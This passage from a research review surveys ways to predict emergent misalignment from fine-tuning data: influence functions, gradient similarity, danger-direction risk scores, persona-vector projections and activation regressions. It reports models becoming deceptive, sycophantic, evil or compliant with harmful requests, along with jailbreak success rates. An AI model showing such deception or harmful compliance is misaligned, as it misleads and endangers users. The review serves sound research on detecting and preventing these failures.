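The part of the margin that depends on intent had not settled by step 20. The average rise was 3.0 nats larger for insecure code than for educational code at step 20 and 4.5 nats larger at the end, so about a third of the final gap came later. Some of that growth may be noise, since the gap has no published margin of error. Still, the steady correlation of about 0.8 can't rule out late changes in the difference between the datasets, because most of the correlation comes from the response they share.

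Measurements during training have not located a clear turning point either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports occasional changes in gradient size and in the direction of the LoRA weights, but these did not reliably coincide with the start of misalignment. The internal drift went back and forth regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The paper also found that misalignment was very sensitive to superficial features of the training data, which would make its timing hard to predict from the topic alone.

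Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model barely became misaligned after training on insecure code, so it is poorly suited to studying when that misalignment appears. After training on bad advice, the same model gave misaligned answers about 28% of the time. A fairer test of whether the forecast can predict behaviour would be to score the first step on the bad-advice data and on a matched harmless dataset, then track both margins and free responses through training.

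## Can data attribution and activations predict misalignment better?

Data attribution can find the training examples that contribute most to emergent misalignment, and retraining has confirmed this. However, the best-tested attribution scores are computed from a model that has already become misaligned, so they can explain the misalignment but not forecast it. Other scores use activations, the internal values a network computes as it reads a text. Some of these scores need only the starting model, and they can rank training data fairly well if the developer already knows which trait to look for.

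The table sorts the main methods by what they need to know.

| What the score uses | What it needs besides the starting model and the data | Did retraining confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on misaligned answers | A model that this data has already misaligned | Yes |
| Similarity to the gradients of misaligned answers | Misaligned answers from such a model | Not tested for insecure code |
| Influence on a trait | A model trained on this data, and a direction for the trait | Yes |
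| One-step updates compared with harmful and safe fine-tuning | Separate harmful and safe fine-tuning runs | Yes, for compliance with harmful requests |
| Activations on the training data | A direction for the trait | Yes, but less reliably for some kinds of data |
| Activations on the test questions | Misalignment scores from a finished run | Doesn't score training data |

### Which bad advice does the most damage?

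In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on wrong advice about careers, cars or education, using 5,900 examples from one field at a time. To find out which examples mattered most, they had the misaligned model answer each of 44 test questions ten times, and a judge scored the answers. They combined the answers' gradients, with opposite signs for answers that scored above and below the average for the same question. This cancels much of what the answers have in common, such as being written in English or giving advice.

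They scored each training example by comparing its gradient with the result, using either an influence function with EK-FAC or plain cosine similarity. To test the scores, they removed a fifth of the data and retrained the model, repeating this 12 times for each way of choosing that fifth. The table shows the results for career advice. WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful text.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
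|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| 20% with the highest influence | About 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | Almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, grouped by influence score, the misalignment rate fell fairly steadily from the highest-scoring tenth to the lowest. The highest-scoring tenth gave a rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the lowest-scoring tenth gave a rate about 20 points below it.

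Training on only the lowest-scoring examples still misaligned the model, so a low score doesn't mean an example is safe. Training on the lowest-scoring fifth also reduced bad answers in the training field, from about 95% to just under 80%. The scores therefore partly measure how strongly each example teaches the narrow task.

The method that was better at recognizing bad advice was not better at finding the advice that causes broad misalignment. In a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. EK-FAC's AUC was only 0.917, but removing its highest-scoring examples reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's.

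The rankings depended on the model as well as the data. Scores from runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for careers and education. Filtering a model's data usually worked less well with another model's scores than with its own, even when both models were from the same family.

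Paulo and colleagues could not fully explain what makes an example influential. Advice with high influence scores tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, such as telling someone who wanted to enter the tech industry to learn only outdated programming languages or get a typewriting certificate. One of the lowest-scoring examples merely recommended a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But a language model's ratings of the examples for qualities like these were less useful for selecting data than the influence scores.

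### The same comparison before fine-tuning

Computing Paulo and colleagues' scores requires a misaligned model. *Follow the Gradient* tests whether a similar signal exists before the model becomes misaligned. It scores 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matched secure coding examples by how closely their gradients resemble the gradients of misaligned answers that a fine-tuned model gave to non-coding questions. To save computation, it uses gradients from only the last four blocks of the network and compresses them. The table shows the AUC for telling insecure code from secure code.

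| Model used for the gradients | Starting weights | After training on insecure code | After training, using the other model's misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

At the starting weights, the scores are close to chance, and Mistral's are slightly higher for secure code. Smaller Qwen2.5-Coder models did no better than 0.590. Even these results relied on knowing in advance which misaligned answers the fine-tuned models would give.

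The link between insecure code and misaligned answers is therefore clear only in Mistral after fine-tuning. Changing features could explain this, but so could the loss derivatives. The fine-tuned models had learned the insecure examples but had not trained on the secure ones, which could make the two sets of gradients differ for reasons unrelated to misalignment. The result for Qwen also depends on which misaligned answers are used, because replacing its answers with Mistral's made the secure code score higher about three times out of four.

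The paper does not retrain models without the highest-scoring insecure code, so it does not test whether the score finds the examples that cause misalignment. Its AUC values measure only how well the score separates two kinds of code. Paulo and colleagues' comparison with WildGuard shows that performance on these two tasks can differ.

On a different safety problem, gradients from a starting model did identify examples whose removal made a model trained without them more resistant to a jailbreak attack. *Follow the Gradient* scored the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe answers from another dataset. The gradients came from Qwen 3 0.6B before any further fine-tuning. Removing the highest-scoring 20% before training Qwen 3 1.7B lowered the automated attack's success rate from 47.7% to 37%. When a language-model judge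 chose the 20% to remove, the rate was 47.3%.

Filtering also helped Llama and Olmo models, but removing more data wasn't always better. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack succeeded 38% of the time without filtering, 30% with a fifth of the data removed and 39% with two-fifths removed. The paper suggests that general safety damage may be easier to trace across models than the indirect link between insecure code and unrelated misbehaviour.

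### Reusing a harmful fine-tuning run

Before a planned fine-tuning run, a developer can train a model on known harmful data and use it to score other datasets. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on unsafe answers and another on safety preferences. They derived a danger direction and a safety direction from the resulting weight changes. An example's risk score measures how much more its one-step update points in the danger direction than in the safety direction.

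They tested the score on ordinary instruction data with no obviously harmful content. They split 5,000 examples from the Dolly dataset into five groups by score and trained Qwen3-8B on each group. The resulting models complied with 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% of harmful requests, in order from the highest-scoring group to the lowest. The score ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 tests, which covered three models, two datasets and two danger directions. Scores from Qwen also ranked the groups correctly for Llama, and scores from Llama ranked them correctly for Qwen.

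The score depends heavily on which weights the researchers use to compute the gradients. They chose weights, including checkpoints from fine-tuning, at which a model's safety was especially sensitive to movement in the danger or safety direction. With gradients from a less sensitive point, the highest-scoring group made the model comply with only 38% of harmful requests. The one-step update is therefore not a forecast from the pretrained weights alone.

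The score also can't predict how much damage a run will do. It scales the update for each weight matrix to the same length, which removes a bias towards short answers but discards the size of the update. Even knowing how far the weights would move might not be enough to predict the damage. In one run on Dolly, Qwen3-8B's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the model moved quickly in the danger direction, then dropped below 1 after the movement had slowed. The tests measured compliance with harmful requests, not misbehaviour on harmless questions.

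### Projecting training data onto a trait

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. Chen, Arditi and colleagues used such vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025) to identify fine-tuning data that would bring out a chosen trait. Their score, the projection difference, is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, a is the activations from one layer, x is a training prompt, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the starting model's own answer. If the training answer scores 5 along v and the model's own answer scores 1, the difference is 4, so training should strengthen the trait. If the model's own answer also scores 5, the difference is zero, so the model has little of the trait left to learn from that example.

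Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive this score from an influence function. They start with an example's influence on the trait's activation in a test prompt, a method they call Concept Influence. Leaving out the inverse Hessian gives, up to sign,

v · M · g, where M = J(test) · J(train)ᵀ

The vector g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Each J describes how the activations on one input change with the weights, so M is an eNTK for activations instead of outputs. Kowal and colleagues replace M with the identity matrix and g with the difference between the two answers' activations, which gives the projection difference.

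The projection difference is therefore a first-order forecast without the kernel. Changes in the kernel can't make it outdated, but it also leaves out how strongly the training example and the test prompt interact. Using it means assuming that a shift in the activations in one context carries over fully to every other context.

Kowal and colleagues tested both methods by retraining Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the other half contained offensive opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the target trait, and training only on those examples increased it. Qwen scored only about 1 out of 100 for evil after training on the full insecure-code dataset, but about ten times higher after training on only the highest-scoring examples.

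Concept Influence performed best in these tests, but it requires a trained model. The projection difference beat standard influence functions when the training data was close to the test topics, as with medical advice and opinions. It was less reliable than influence functions on mathematical mistakes, and an even simpler score, which leaves out the model's own answer, sometimes failed completely on that data. A forecast would be most useful for data like this, because its connection to evil is hard to see by reading it.

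The activation scores take much less time to compute than Concept Influence. For 1,000 examples, the projection difference took 142 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian. The simpler score took 57 seconds and worked well on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on the full collection raised Qwen2-7B's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that scored lowest for evil raised it only to 0.8 and improved instruction following by the same amount.

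All these tests check only rankings, but a developer deciding whether to train at all would need to know how much a trait would change.

### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Activations on the test questions can help predict where misalignment will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues recorded these activations before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless the model's answers would be afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100. They summarized each question by the strength of its activations in 150 random directions, then fitted a linear regression and tested it on held-out questions.

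The table shows results for activations from two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. Each range covers activations taken from the question's last token and activations averaged over all its tokens. The baseline predicts the average score for every question.

| Training data and test questions | Variance explained (R²) | Typical error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, 1,414 general questions | 0.39 to 0.44 | 19.7 to 20.6 | 26.5 |
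| Risky financial advice, 320 harmfulness questions | 0.49 to 0.52 | 16.4 to 17.1 | 24.1 |
| Insecure code, 320 harmfulness questions | 0.22 to 0.38 | 18.6 to 20.8 | 24.0 |

When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores between questions, the regression explained none of the variance, so the relationship isn't due to chance. But fitting the regression requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. A developer can therefore use it to avoid testing every question after a run, but not to predict before the run whether the model will become misaligned.

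It also doesn't use the training data. Some questions may draw harmful answers from any weakened model, and a regression can learn this without any information about insecure code or financial advice. The same problem affected *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, where the first-step score mostly predicted how easily training shifted the model on each prompt. A baseline that predicts each question's score from models trained on other datasets would be harder to beat than one that predicts the average.

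Zhang and colleagues also found that the more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two sets of activations shifted during training. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variance in the similarity of the shifts, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained 26%.

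This measure needs only the starting model and the prompts, and it gives some indication of how broadly a model will generalize from narrow fine-tuning. But it doesn't use the answers, so two datasets with the same prompts and opposite answers would get the same score. A forecast of misalignment would have to combine it with a measure of what the model learns from the answers, such as the projection difference.

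### Why activations may hold up better than gradients

Many different weight changes can have the same effect on a model's activations. For example, if two weights feed the same activation and training can't change one of them, it can change the other, and the activation can end up at the same value. A gradient describes which weight changes would reduce the loss fastest at one moment, and those can change as the features change. A direction in the activations may remain a useful predictor as long as it still represents the same thing.

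Nadaf's experiments support this idea. Before fine-tuning, he had a model read the same answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activations gave him a small set of directions related to the speaker's character. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

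When he instead removed the character directions from the weight gradients, the rate was 26.6%, almost the same as the 26.7% for unmodified training. The activations of three separately trained misaligned models also shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random updates.

The comparison between activations and gradients isn't entirely fair, because the gradient experiment trained only two kinds of weight matrix and the activation experiment trained seven. Removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice. The removal may have prevented the model from representing any bad character, which would block misalignment without showing how learning to give bad advice leads to broader misalignment.

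One set of directions does not account for all the misbehaviour, since removing them only after fine-tuning eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. The BLOCK-EM experiments suggest that activation directions can also become less reliable with longer training. None of these interventions tests how well a starting activation score predicts the final misalignment rate.

### Equal rates can hide different behaviour

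Every method that scores training data in this way needs a target, such as a set of bad answers or a trait vector. A vector for evil may not help predict deception if the two are unrelated in the model's activations. The usual target in research on emergent misalignment is the share of misaligned answers to a few questions. This is broader, but it doesn't show what kind of misbehaviour has changed.

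Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how much this single rate leaves out. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice, with 3,202 items. They excluded items from the same subject area as the training data. They expressed the shift in each behaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse. If a model was deceptive 50% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

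The misalignment rate on the original study's eight questions correlated strongly with the average shift, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 104 fine-tuned models. But it did not explain 40.5% of the variation in the eight behaviours. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times the difference expected from measurement noise.

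Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on a dataset of bad mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception. A developer who correctly forecast a rate of zero for either dataset could have concluded that it was harmless.

Similar rates above zero can be just as misleading. Training on sycophantic answers gave a rate of 0.17 and training on wrong financial advice gave 0.18, but the sycophantic data caused more than twice the average shift across the eight behaviours. The single rate explained only 28% of the variation in deception, the hardest behaviour to infer from it, compared with 79% for hostility to humans.

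These figures are limited because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and compared the final rate on the eight questions with the change from the starting model on the other tests. Many fine-tuned models also became less coherent, so the behaviour scores cover only the answers that still made sense.

The size of the shift depends as much on the model as on the target. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers suggest that LoRA may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because it left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged. A score based only on how harmful the data looks would give both models the same forecast.

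Activation scores make it fairly easy to forecast several behaviours separately. Once a developer has stored the activations for a dataset, each additional behaviour needs only a new vector and one inner product per example. However, a behaviour that nobody thought to define would have no vector, and therefore no forecast.
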